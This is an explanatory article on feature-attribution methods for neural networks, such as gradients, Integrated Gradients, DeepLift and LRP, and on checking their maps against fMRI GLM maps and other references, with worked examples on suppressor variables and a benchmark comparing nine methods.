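# Checking feature-attribution maps against an independent reference, and how the similarity measure affects the result

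## What is an attribution map, and what would make it correct?

An attribution map is a set of scores, one for each part of an input, meant to indicate how much each part mattered to a trained model's output. The parts are pixels in a photograph, words in a sentence, or small cubes of tissue in a brain scan. Researchers compute these maps because a neural network's output does not come with an explanation. If a network labels a brain scan "faces", for example, a neuroscientist cannot tell from the label which part of the brain mattered. The map also needs checking, but usually nobody knows what the correct map is. One option is to compare it with something obtained without the network, such as a statistical map of brain activity or a signal that the experimenter placed in the data. How useful that comparison is depends on how one defines a correct map.

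The model is usually a classifier, a function that takes an input and returns one score per category. In a neural network, this function is a stack of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and passes them through a simple nonlinear function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights on labelled examples until the right category usually gets the highest score. Attribution methods analyse the trained function with its weights fixed.

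Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, state the task formally. Take an input x with features x₁, …, xₙ and write f(x) for the network's score for one category. An attribution method returns n numbers r₁, …, rₙ, the contribution of each feature to that score. Laid out in the shape of the input, the numbers form the attribution map, which most papers print as a heatmap with red for features that raise the score and blue for features that lower it. (People also attribute outputs to training examples or to a network's internal components. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats these as separate problems, and only attribution to input features matters for what follows.)

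### Brain images, decoding and GLM maps

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records a signal that depends on blood oxygen, which changes with nearby neural activity. The image consists of voxels, small cubes that are the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels. *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models* (Thomas, Ré and Poldrack, 2023) compares attribution methods using Human Connectome Project scans with voxels 2 mm on each side.

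Decoding means predicting a person's mental state from such an image. In one of the tasks, people in the scanner tapped the fingers of the left or right hand, squeezed the toes of the left or right foot, or moved the tongue. The network had to predict which of the five movements they were making from a map of brain activity during that period. A decoder that does this well has learned some regularity connecting activity and movement, and an attribution map is supposed to help locate that regularity.

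Neuroscientists used general linear models (GLMs) to relate brain activity to tasks long before they had deep networks. A GLM describes the signal in a voxel over time as a weighted sum of the expected blood response to each condition and nuisance terms such as head movement and slow scanner drift. The analyst fits the weights for each voxel separately and tests whether the weight for one condition differs from the weights for the others. The analyst does this for every participant, then combines the participants in a second stage to produce a GLM map, which has one statistic per voxel. In a map of "faces against all other pictures", a high positive value marks a voxel that was reliably more active when people saw faces, and a negative value marks one that was less active.

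### How the methods compute their scores

Thomas and colleagues sort the methods common in this field into three families. Sensitivity analysis is the oldest, and its basic form is the gradient. Nudge one feature slightly, hold the rest still, and record how fast the score changes:

rᵢ = |∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|

Some authors keep the sign of each attribution value. Thomas and colleagues take the absolute value, which discards the difference between evidence for a category and evidence against it.

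Gradients of deep networks fluctuate sharply over small distances, which makes the maps look noisy. SmoothGrad therefore averages over K copies of the input, each with random Gaussian noise εₖ added:

rᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ |∂f(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ|

Thomas and colleagues set K to 50. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that averaging signed gradients gives exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the network, but taking absolute values before averaging gives a map that is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

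Software computes gradients layer by layer, from the output back to the input. Guided Backpropagation modifies this computation by letting only non-negative values through at each ReLU, so the result at the input is no longer a derivative of f.

Guided Grad-CAM adds a second ingredient, and it applies to convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters over the image and record in an activation map Aₖ where filter k responded. The method takes the last convolutional layer and averages the gradient of the score over all D positions d of each activation map, which gives the filter a weight αₖ. It then adds up the weighted activation maps and keeps the positive part:

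αₖ = (1/D) Σ ∂f/∂Aₖ(d), coarse map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Enlarged to the size of the input and multiplied by the Guided Backpropagation scores, the coarse map becomes the final one.

All of these depend on local slopes, and a local slope can miss a feature that mattered. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-feature example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. But the function is flat beyond x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero, and the only feature gets zero attribution even though it caused the whole change.

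Baseline-based attribution gets round this by comparing the output for the input with the output for a neutral input b, the baseline, which might be a black image or a brain map of zeros. (Thomas and colleagues call the family reference-based. "Baseline" keeps it apart from reference maps, which come from outside the attribution method altogether.) Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, collects the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input:

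rᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-feature example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. More generally, the scores of Integrated Gradients add up to f(x) − f(b).

How the total splits among the features depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns ½ to each feature. From the baseline (1, 0), it assigns 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second. Both results are correct, because each decomposes the change in f from a different baseline. Thomas and colleagues used two baselines, an all-zero map and the average of the dataset, and took the mean of the two attributions.

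DeepLift avoids stepping along the line. It runs the network once on the input and once on the baseline and records the value of every unit in both runs. At each nonlinear function g it then replaces the derivative with the slope between the two recorded points, (g(z) − g(z′))/(z − z′), where z comes from the input and z′ from the baseline. Chaining these slopes back through the layers yields a multiplier mᵢ for each feature, and the score is

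rᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) mᵢ

Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLift closely matched Integrated Gradients, with much less computation, in most of the networks they tried, but not in a recurrent network whose units multiply each other's values. DeepLift SHAP repeats the procedure with many baselines drawn at random from the data (50 in the fMRI study) and averages the results. The average is meant to approximate Shapley values. In cooperative game theory, a player's Shapley value is what that player adds to the group, averaged over every order in which the players could have joined.

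Backward decomposition starts from the output score and divides it up. In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), each unit j holds some amount of relevance rⱼ and hands it down to the units below in proportion to what they fed into it. With aᵢ for the value of a lower unit and wᵢⱼ for the weight connecting it to unit j:

rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) rⱼ

In this basic form, every layer has the same total relevance, so the scores at the input sum to f(x). Practitioners vary the rule from layer to layer. For the convolutional layers, Thomas and colleagues used a version that gives extra weight to positive contributions.

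That leaves Input×Gradient, which fits none of the families neatly:

rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Input×Gradient is an extension of the gradient, as Thomas and colleagues describe it, but it is also a one-step approximation to Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. Ancona and colleagues proved that one common version of LRP produces exactly the same scores as Input×Gradient when ReLUs are the only nonlinear functions in the network. So the families of methods overlap more than their names suggest, and multiplying by the input matters a good deal.

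For example, suppose a model with two features computes f = 2a − b. If a = 1 and b = 3, the output is −1.

| Method | Score for a | Score for b |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, with sign | 2 | −1 |
| Gradient, absolute value | 2 | 1 |
| Input×Gradient | 2 | −3 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline a = 0, b = 0 | 2 | −3 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline a = 0, b = 3 | 2 | 0 |

The gradient ranks a as the more important feature because a unit change in a moves the output twice as far as a unit change in b. Input×Gradient ranks b higher because b lowered the output by 3, while a raised it by only 2. The gradient shows how to change the output, whereas Input×Gradient accounts for why the output is −1 rather than the 0 that an input of zeros would give. In the last row, b rightly gets zero because it equals its baseline.

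Ancona and colleagues illustrate the same point with an investment example. Suppose capital after ten years is 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another, and someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. An extra dollar would add far more to the final capital if it went into the second investment, even though that investment accounts for only $10,000 of the $115,000 total.

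### Two meanings of "correct"

Given examples like these, Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two disagreeing maps is correct is usually ill-posed, since each method makes its own assumptions about what a feature is compared with. That seems right, but people who compute attribution maps generally want to know something specific, and once they have said what it is, a map can be wrong about it.

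Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, distinguish the two things people most often want an attribution to describe, the model and the data. Their clearest example uses health records from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but deliberately leaving out body mass index. They computed Shapley values in two ways. The interventional version breaks the statistical ties between known and unknown features, and it gave body mass index a score of zero. The observational version fills in the unknown features according to their correlations with the known ones, and it gave body mass index some of the credit that would otherwise have gone to the features the model did use.

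The second result is false as an account of the model, which had no access to body mass index, but it is reasonable as an account of where one could find information about mortality. Chen and colleagues think each version is useful for some purposes, and they tested this on two problems. For loan applications, they took the features that each version ranked highest for an applicant and reset them to average values one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking, as one would expect, because changing a feature that the model ignores cannot change its prediction. For finding genes, they took real gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, plus noise. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40.

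An attribution map can be correct in two senses. It can be faithful, meaning that it shows what the model used, which is what a bank needs when it has to explain a refusal. A map can also be correct because it shows where the data carry information about the target. A biologist looking for genes needs this, as does a neuroscientist who trains a decoder only as a tool for learning where the brain handles faces.

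An outside reference addresses the second meaning. A GLM map contains no information about the network, so it would be the same if the researchers had trained a different network or none at all. The same constraint applies to the method introduced in *ExplainerPFN* (2026), which produces feature scores from the data and the model's predictions, without access to the model itself. The paper describes its explanations as necessarily true to the data, because they can't be faithful to the model without that access.

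Agreement with a reference can still count as evidence of faithfulness, but only if the network relied on the places the reference marks. High accuracy does not guarantee this. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that even a network that classifies every example in a dataset correctly may not have learned the rule that produced the labels. It therefore designs the network as well as the data, so that the experimenter knows what the network computes. Researchers studying ordinary trained networks do not have this knowledge. Their network may use only part of the available signal, or it may rely on a suppressor, a feature unrelated to the target that helps by cancelling noise in other features.

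A popular check in computer vision uses photographs in which people have drawn a box around the object and measures how much of the attribution falls inside the box. Sundararajan and colleagues were wary of it because context outside the box may well contribute to a network's prediction. In their photograph of a cabbage butterfly, for example, Integrated Gradients also gave credit to pixels on the leaf. A low score could therefore reflect the network's use of context, or a box that leaves out relevant pixels, even when the attribution method is correct. They could think of no empirical test that separated a faulty method from a faulty model, so they turned to mathematical axioms instead.

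### Why looking at the maps does not settle it

People often judge attribution maps by eye. Ancona and colleagues object that this favours methods that match the viewer's expectations over methods that may reflect the network better. In their example, a handwritten zero, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit. A rival method, which blanks out one pixel at a time and records the change in the network's output, did not. When the team deleted pixels in the order each map suggested, the rival's top pixels had the larger effect at first, and Integrated Gradients overtook it only after about 20 deletions. A viewer may still be tempted to prefer Integrated Gradients, because the hole is such a natural clue for a zero. Brain maps are even harder to judge by eye, and Thomas and colleagues report that those from different methods are often hard to tell apart.

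Agreement between several attribution methods can also be weak evidence that their maps are correct, as a recent study shows. In *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation*, Rahman, Shuva and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict children's scores on cognitive tests from several kinds of brain scan. The inputs were measurements of whole brain regions and the connections between them, so the attributions belong to regions and connections rather than voxels. They applied Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero, Input×Gradient, and the signed gradient, then correlated the magnitudes of the attribution scores.

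Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient correlated at 0.96 or more in all the configurations tested. The plain gradient's correlations with the other two were close to zero or negative. For crystallized cognition, roughly a person's accumulated knowledge, its correlation with Integrated Gradients was −0.35. With the same networks and the same children, a researcher could therefore have found reassuring agreement or worrying disagreement, depending on which two methods they compared.

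The formulas largely explain this. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients multiplies each feature's value by an average of gradients, and Input×Gradient multiplies the same value by a single gradient, whereas the plain gradient leaves the value out. Averaging over participants may have widened the gap. Rahman and colleagues averaged the signed scores before taking magnitudes, and they had standardised the continuous inputs so that zero was a typical value. In a linear model, this would reduce a continuous feature's Input×Gradient score to its weight times an average value close to zero, while the plain gradient would return the weight. Their networks were not linear, so this can only be part of the explanation, but it is a reason to be cautious about the exact figure of −0.35.

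Rahman and colleagues write that the agreement "does not independently validate biological relevance", and that consistency between two related methods does not establish fidelity to the model either. The warning applies to their own summary ranking of brain features, which is the plain average of the three methods' rescaled scores. Two of the three methods produce nearly the same map, so the input-scaled view of importance gets two-thirds of the weight. Rahman and colleagues present the ranking as a descriptive summary and explicitly not as a validation of the explanations.

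## Why can a correct explanation differ from the reference?

Attribution methods can agree with one another and all be wrong, which is a reason to check them against a map from outside the network. However, a faithful attribution map can disagree with an accurate reference, because the network may rely on suppressors (features that are unrelated to the target but help cancel noise in other features) or use only part of the signal. Interpreting a disagreement therefore requires knowing what the reference measures and where it came from.

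### Where references come from

In brain imaging, the easiest reference to obtain is a GLM map made from the same scans that trained the network. It is evidence of how activity differed between mental states in that one dataset. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022) used this kind of reference in *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models*, an earlier preprint of their fMRI benchmark. They reduced each trial to one map of brain activity, trained the network to decode these trial maps, and made the GLM maps from the trial maps of the same experiments. They kept every fifth person's data out of training to test the decoder on new people. But the new people did the same task under the same conditions, so an incidental feature of the experiment can still affect both maps. Suppose people tended to hold their breath while squeezing their toes. Breathing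 affects blood oxygen, so the effect could appear in both the network's map and the GLM map, and the two could match for a reason that has little to do with moving toes.

A meta-analysis pools the published results of many studies, with other participants and usually other scanners, so a quirk of one dataset is unlikely to affect the result much. It gives evidence of where researchers generally find activity for faces, for example, but the activity in a particular experiment may not be in exactly the same place. Its data are also more independent of that experiment than its methods are. Neuroimaging relied for many years mostly on tests of one measurement channel at a time, as Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) note in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. The pooled map will tend to miss whatever those tests miss.

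In medical imaging, the usual reference is an outline drawn by an expert. In the best-known comparison of this kind, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues tested seven attribution methods on ten common conditions. All seven located the conditions less well than radiologists did. For Grad-CAM, used without Guided Backpropagation, the gap was widest when the diseased area was small or had a complex shape. That is probably a limitation of the method, which produces coarse maps. But Grad-CAM also located disease better when the network was more confident, so some of the gap may be due to the networks.

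The radiologists' outlines are independent of the network but less clearly independent of its training data, since the labels on medical images usually come from radiologists as well. The outlines show where an expert sees disease, but as with the boxes drawn on photographs, the network may have used other parts of the image. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, mention networks that rely on chest tubes or on markers left by portable X-ray machines instead of signs of disease. A faithful map would highlight the tube and score badly as a result, even though a hospital would want to know that the network relied on it. The network may also rely on a real sign of disease that radiologists do not know, and they would then reject a correct explanation.

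When the experimenter plants the signal, its location is known and doesn't have to be estimated from noisy data. This reference is evidence of where the data carry information about the target, and it is as reliable as the construction of the dataset. But a good model may still use more than the marked area. In the image sets of *EXACT* (2024), a benchmark for attribution methods, one class has a T-shaped pattern near one corner and the other has an L-shaped pattern near the opposite corner. Some versions hide the shapes in smoothed noise, so each pixel's noise resembles its neighbours'. A pixel just outside the T contains no part of the T, but its noise resembles the noise on the nearby pixels of the T. A network can use that pixel to remove some of the noise from its neighbours, which makes it a suppressor.

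### A feature that helps without carrying any signal

The effect is easiest to see with two voxels, in an example that Haufe and Meinecke's team use to open their argument. Let s be the brain signal that a decoder has to recover, and let n be a disturbance such as the heartbeat. The first voxel records both and the second records only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + n, x₂ = n

Suppose s and n are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear decoder is f = x₁ − x₂, because the disturbance cancels and leaves exactly s. Its weights, (1, −1), are equal in magnitude for both voxels. The reference tests each voxel separately and marks only the first, because the covariance with s is 1 for the first voxel and 0 for the second.

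The attribution methods mostly follow the decoder. The absolute gradient is (1, 1) for every scan. For a scan with s = 1 and n = 2, the voxels have values of 3 and 2, and Input×Gradient gives them scores of 3 and −2. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores from a baseline of zeros. These scores add up to 1, the decoder's output, and are a correct account of how the decoder reached it. Compared with the reference, however, all three maps have a false positive in the second voxel.

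The decoder depends heavily on that voxel. Setting x₂ to zero without changing the weights makes the output s + n and raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1, which is no better than always answering zero. Retraining on the first voxel alone gives a best weight of ½ and reduces the error only to ½. A suppressor can even have the larger weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, one channel correlates with the class label at 0.83 and a second at 0.04, but the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The combination correlates with the label at 0.92.

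Haufe and colleagues explain this by distinguishing forward models from backward models. A GLM is a forward model, which describes how the measured data arise from the experimental condition. A decoder is a backward model, which estimates the condition from the data. Its weights serve both to amplify the signal and to cancel the noise, and nobody can tell from a single weight which of these it does. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) write in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that a weight reflects what a voxel contributes given everything else in the model, not how well the voxel predicts by itself.

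For linear decoders, Haufe and Meinecke's team showed how to get from the weights w to a pattern a, which indicates how strongly the extracted signal appears in each voxel. Write Σ for the covariance matrix of the voxels. The pattern is

a = Σw / Var(f)

In the example, the variances of x₁ and x₂ are 2 and 1 and their covariance is 1. The first entry of Σw is 2·1 + 1·(−1) = 1, and the second is 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0. The output has variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), the same as the reference.

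If a decoder is fitted by ordinary least squares, its pattern is bound to agree with a voxel-by-voxel analysis, so the agreement does not test the decoder. The decoder's weights are w = Σ⁻¹c, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the voxels and c lists each voxel's covariance with the target. The pattern is Σw, which equals c. Haufe and colleagues conclude that the pattern from such a decoder adds nothing to a voxel-by-voxel analysis. The equivalence is no longer exact when the fitting procedure penalises large weights or minimises something other than squared error. *Network-level enrichment provides a framework for biological interpretation of machine learning results* also points out, for a model that estimates age from brain connectivity, that the pattern is a covariance with the model's prediction. If the predicted age is systematically off, the pattern describes the prediction and not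 the person's actual age.

Their simulation illustrates how large the difference can be. They generated 100 datasets on an 8 × 8 grid of channels, in which the signal made up 10% of the recording, a distractor 60%, and other noise the rest. The signal appeared in the upper and lower left corners, and the distractor in the upper left and upper right. They trained logistic regression classifiers and correlated the weights with the true signal pattern. The correlation was 0.44 without a penalty on the weights, and 0.65 or 0.76 with one, depending on the kind of penalty. All three classifiers consistently put large weights in the upper right corner across datasets, although there was no signal there. The patterns computed from the same classifiers correlated with the true signal pattern at 0.96 to 0.99.

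The simulation also shows that a reference can be inaccurate. Each channel's covariance with the class label recovered the signal about as well as the patterns did, but its correlation with the label recovered the signal less well, scoring only 0.87. Correlation divides by the total variation in a channel, so it dropped sharply in the upper left corner, where the distractor was strong, even though the signal there was as strong as in the lower left. The test statistics in a GLM map are also effects divided by their variability. A low value in such a map can therefore come from a weak signal or from high noise, so an attribution map that gives that location a high score may be right about the signal.

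### Duplicate features and features that work only together

A reference can also mark more than the model uses. Suppose two voxels record the same signal without noise, x₁ = x₂ = s, and the decoder is f = x₁. The decoder recovers s perfectly, its gradient is (1, 0), and its output doesn't depend on x₂. A reference made by testing each voxel separately marks both. Counting the second voxel as a miss penalizes the attribution method, even though training produced a decoder that doesn't use that voxel.

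The LASSO fits a decoder while penalising the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that it may arbitrarily pick one of two equally informative voxels. Neighbouring voxels often carry similar signals, so a LASSO decoder can give a scattered map of a region that a GLM shows as a solid patch. Converting the weights to a pattern fills in the missing voxel, because Σw is (1, 1) in this example. The result agrees with the GLM but no longer shows which voxel the decoder uses.

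The opposite problem arises when features are informative only together. Let x₁ and x₂ each be −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and let the target be y = x₁x₂. Knowing x₁ alone leaves the two values of y equally likely, and so does knowing x₂ alone. Knowing both settles the matter. A decoder that computes the product makes no errors, and its attribution map should include both features, but a voxel-by-voxel test finds nothing however many scans there are. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use a product like this to argue that judging features one by one is not enough. (Their version has features that are 0 or 1, in which case each feature does carry some information by itself. The values −1 and 1 make the point exactly.)

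The target has variance 1 in all three examples, so always predicting zero would give a mean squared error of 1. Each model has an error of 0 before any of its inputs is set to zero.

| Example | Model | Absolute gradient | Error with x₁ set to 0 | Error with x₂ set to 0 | Covariance with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor | x₁ − x₂ | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Duplicates | x₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) |
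| Joint information | x₁x₂ | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | (0, 0) |

The gradient marks exactly the features whose removal does damage, and it differs from the covariance map every time.

Researchers use deep networks partly to find joint information, but any benchmark built on GLM maps would give a network a lower score for finding a real interaction between two distant regions. One alternative reference is the searchlight, in which researchers train a small decoder on the voxels around each point in the brain and map its accuracy. Kriegeskorte and Douglas recommend interpreting such accuracies instead of weights. A searchlight with a suitable decoder could detect the joint information in the product example if both voxels fell inside the same neighbourhood, but not if they lay on opposite sides of the brain. It also locates information only to within a neighbourhood, so it would be a blurrier reference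 for an attribution map that has one score per voxel.

### Should a suppressor count as important?

Researchers agree on the arithmetic of the suppressor example but disagree about whether it is a mistake for an attribution method to highlight x₂. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that it is, at least for most intended uses. They propose the statistical association property, which requires that a method give a feature importance only if the feature by itself is statistically associated with the target. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP all lack this property because in a linear model their scores follow the weights. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) takes the same view of suppressors and extends the problem to non-linear models.

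Their criterion is meant for people who want to learn about the world from a model, or to judge a model by what they know about the world. They give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure also varies with age for reasons unrelated to the disease, so a good model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees age highlighted may conclude that age predicts the disease, or distrust a model that is working properly. Similarly, a hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be using it to predict performance or to remove its influence from another measurement, and the attribution score does not show which. In the 2013 paper's example of a surgeon deciding where it is safe to cut, highlighting a voxel that only cancels noise could be disastrous.

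They also question whether the model uses a suppressor at all. In the two-voxel example, the output is s, which is independent of n. If the heartbeat gets stronger, x₁ and x₂ rise together and the output stays the same. To see x₂ affect the output, someone would have to change it while holding x₁ fixed, which never happens in the scanner.

The opposing criterion, faithfulness, requires x₂ to appear in the map because the function depends on it, whatever its relation to the target. Sundararajan and colleagues adopt a version of this as an axiom. If an input and its baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must receive a nonzero score. Any method that obeys the axiom will sometimes highlight x₂. Thomas and colleagues define faithfulness by whether a map finds the voxels that the model needs for accurate decoding, and x₂ also qualifies under that definition. They measure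 faithfulness separately from similarity to the GLM map and recommend different methods for understanding the model and for understanding the brain.

A developer who wants to know which inputs can be safely removed needs a faithful explanation. As the table shows, dropping x₂ because it has no association with the target would ruin the decoder. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues accept that a developer may want the full set of features a model uses, and say that no single explanation can serve every purpose. They object to treating faithfulness as general proof of correctness. Tests that delete features and measure the drop in accuracy will score a method higher for highlighting suppressors, so these tests cannot show that the method is fit for scientific discovery.

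Including suppressors in the map can also show how a model might fail. Clark and colleagues contrast suppressors with confounded features, which are associated with the target because of some outside cause. A watermark that appears mostly on photographs of dogs is confounded, and relying on it can hurt a network's performance on new photographs. Suppression often helps, but only while the noise in the two features stays linked. Suppose a new scanner replaces the noise in the second voxel with independent noise, also of variance 1. The output of x₁ − x₂ then contains the signal plus two unrelated disturbances, and its error is 2, twice that of always answering zero. A map that left out x₂ because it has no association with the target would have hidden the model's dependence on it.

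In the duplicate example, both voxels are associated with the target, so a map that attributed all the importance to x₂, which the decoder ignores, would meet the association criterion. A map with no scores would also pass, because the criterion rules out false positives but not misses. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues describe the criterion as necessary but not sufficient.

The product example is harder to reconcile with the criterion. Neither feature is associated with the target by itself, so the criterion forbids giving importance to either, although together they determine the target completely. Counting a feature as associated if it becomes informative once the other features are known would admit both factors, but it would also admit the suppressor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) notes that a suppressor is independent of the target on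 its own and becomes dependent on it given the other feature. The same is true of each factor in the product, so a rule based only on whether a feature is informative alone or in combination cannot keep the factors and exclude the suppressor.

Martin and Haufe therefore bring in causal knowledge. Their example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In their model, glucose is 85 plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. Without the noise, a reading of 125 fits both a healthy patient who ate 100 units of carbohydrate and a diabetic who ate nothing. A good predictor must take breakfast into account, so ordinary Shapley values show carbohydrates lowering the risk of diabetes, which is absurd as medical advice. Martin and Haufe change the calculation so that the other features are set by intervention instead of observed.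 Fixing a patient's glucose from outside would break its link with both breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrates get no credit. Both features still get credit in the product example, where they cause the target.

This gives the intuitively right answer in both cases, but someone has to supply the causal diagram. For a brain decoder, the diagram would have to show which voxels respond to the stimulus and which only share noise with those that do, and that is most of what the researcher hoped to learn from the map.

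It is unclear how often suppressors matter for real networks. Suppressors arise when features have correlated noise, and Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that the noise in nearby fMRI voxels is highly correlated. But *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* acknowledges that their practical effect is hard to estimate and probably differs a good deal between fields. It recommends that researchers simulate data resembling their own before interpreting a map.

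## What happened when nine methods were compared with fMRI maps?

Thomas and colleagues asked which attribution method a neuroscientist should apply to a mental state decoder, and their answer depends on what the neuroscientist wants to learn. Sensitivity analyses produced the maps that best matched other maps of brain activity. Baseline-based attribution and backward decomposition were better at finding the voxels whose removal sharply reduced the decoder's performance. Thomas and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between alignment with other brain maps and faithfulness to the decoder. Their evidence on alignment is fairly strong, but their evidence on faithfulness is weaker because the test closely resembles what the methods that did best on it compute.

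### The experiments and the networks

Two of the three datasets come from the Human Connectome Project, with 44 randomly selected people in each. One covers the motor task, with five movements of the fingers, toes and tongue. The other covers a working-memory task, in which people looked at pictures of body parts, faces, places or tools and judged whether each one matched either the picture two places back or a target shown at the start of the block. The networks had to identify the kind of picture. The third dataset comes from an earlier experiment of 58 people on pain and social rejection. In some trials they felt a hot stimulus on the left forearm, and in others they looked at a photograph of a former partner and thought about the break-up. The networks had to distinguish heat trials from rejection trials.

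Each input was a map of brain activity for one trial, with one GLM estimate per voxel. Thomas and colleagues set aside a random 20% of the people for testing, about nine in each Connectome dataset and about twelve in the other. They tried 192 configurations per dataset and settled on small networks, with three or four convolutional layers and four or eight filters per layer. They then trained ten networks per dataset, changing only the random seed and the split between training and validation data, because chance events during training can affect a network's performance.

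| Dataset | People | States | Chance accuracy | Mean test accuracy | Range over ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 44 | 5 | 20% | 96.2% | 94.4–98.8% |
| Working memory | 44 | 4 | 25% | 77.8% | 71.9–82.0% |
| Pain and rejection | 58 | 2 | 50% | 89.3% | 86.9–91.5% |

The working-memory networks had the lowest accuracy despite having only four states to choose from, and they mainly confused body parts with tools.

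### How single trials became group maps

An attribution method gives one map for each trial and each network, whereas a GLM map summarises a group of people. To make the two comparable, Thomas and colleagues put the attribution scores through the same two-stage analysis as the brain activity.

The study computed an attribution map for every test trial with each of the nine methods and each of the ten networks. Each map explained the network's score for the state the person was actually in, even if the network had chosen another. In the working-memory data, the networks were wrong on about 22% of the test trials, so many of those maps explain an answer the network did not give.

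The first stage works on one person at a time. Write rᵥ(t, m) for the score of voxel v in trial t according to network m. In simplified form, the analysis fits

rᵥ(t, m) = βᵥ(state of t) + γᵥ(m) + δᵥ S(t, m) + error

The β terms give the voxel's typical score in each state. The γ terms account for differences between the ten networks. S is the sum of the scores in that attribution map, which Thomas and colleagues included because the total can vary with, for example, how certain the network is. They then contrasted β for one state, such as faces, with β for all the other states.

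In the second stage, the researchers blurred each person's contrast map slightly and tested at each voxel whether the contrast was reliable across people. The resulting group attribution map has one Z-score per voxel.

Because the group attribution map is a contrast, it leaves out part of what the network used, and an area that is blank on the map may still be one the network relied on. If a voxel typically scores 5 in faces trials and 5 in all the others, its contrast is zero, although the network may rely on it in both cases. A voxel that scores 5 for faces and 1 for the rest gets a contrast of 4. The contrast can also be negative, even for the gradient, whose scores are absolute values before this analysis. A GLM map is also a contrast, so the two maps are properly matched.

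The second reference came from NeuroQuery, a tool that takes a phrase such as "face perception" and predicts which parts of the brain researchers would report for it. Its predictions draw on 7,547 neuroscience terms in 13,459 publications. NeuroQuery did not distinguish left from right movements well, so Thomas and colleagues used its "hand" and "foot" maps for both sides. As a result, the meta-analysis maps for four of the five motor states can't show whether an attribution method found the correct side of the brain.

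### Which maps matched the references

For faces, both references and most of the methods highlighted the fusiform face area, which is known to respond to faces. DeepLift SHAP marked only a small part of it. The GLM map also showed activity in the upper part of the superior temporal gyrus and in parts of the supramarginal gyrus and precuneus. These areas appeared in the maps from Gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation, and partly in the one from Guided Grad-CAM. They were missing from the other methods' maps, except that DeepLift SHAP assigned some relevance to the precuneus.

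Thomas and colleagues compared the maps using mutual information, which measures how much knowing a voxel's value in one map reduces uncertainty about its value in the other. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM scored highest in all three datasets, with both references, followed by Gradient and SmoothGrad. The same four methods also led when Thomas and colleagues compared individual people's attribution maps with the group references. This second comparison is useful because a single person's map does not depend on the second stage of the analysis.

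Thomas and colleagues then repeated the comparison between attribution maps and GLM maps, using Pearson correlation instead of mutual information. They found the same pattern and a strong positive association between the two measures, so the ranking does not depend on their original choice of measure. They present the correlations in a supplementary figure and give no coefficients in the text. Their published code includes the script for that figure but not the result files. It also comes with the trial maps, from which someone could recompute the values.

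The Pearson check covers the GLM maps but not the meta-analysis. It also uses the same attribution maps, so it would not reveal a problem in how Thomas and colleagues made them.

### Which maps found the voxels the networks needed

To measure faithfulness, Thomas and colleagues ranked the voxels of each test map by their attribution scores and set the highest-ranked ones to zero. They increased the share of zeroed voxels from 0% to 50% and recorded the share at which the network's accuracy first fell to chance. If a method gives its highest scores to the voxels the network relies on, accuracy should fall to chance early.

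DeepLift, DeepLift SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LRP and Input×Gradient all reached the same result with fewer voxels than the four sensitivity analyses did. This is almost the reverse of the alignment result. The methods that matched the references best were all worse at finding the voxels needed for decoding, and none of the nine did both well.

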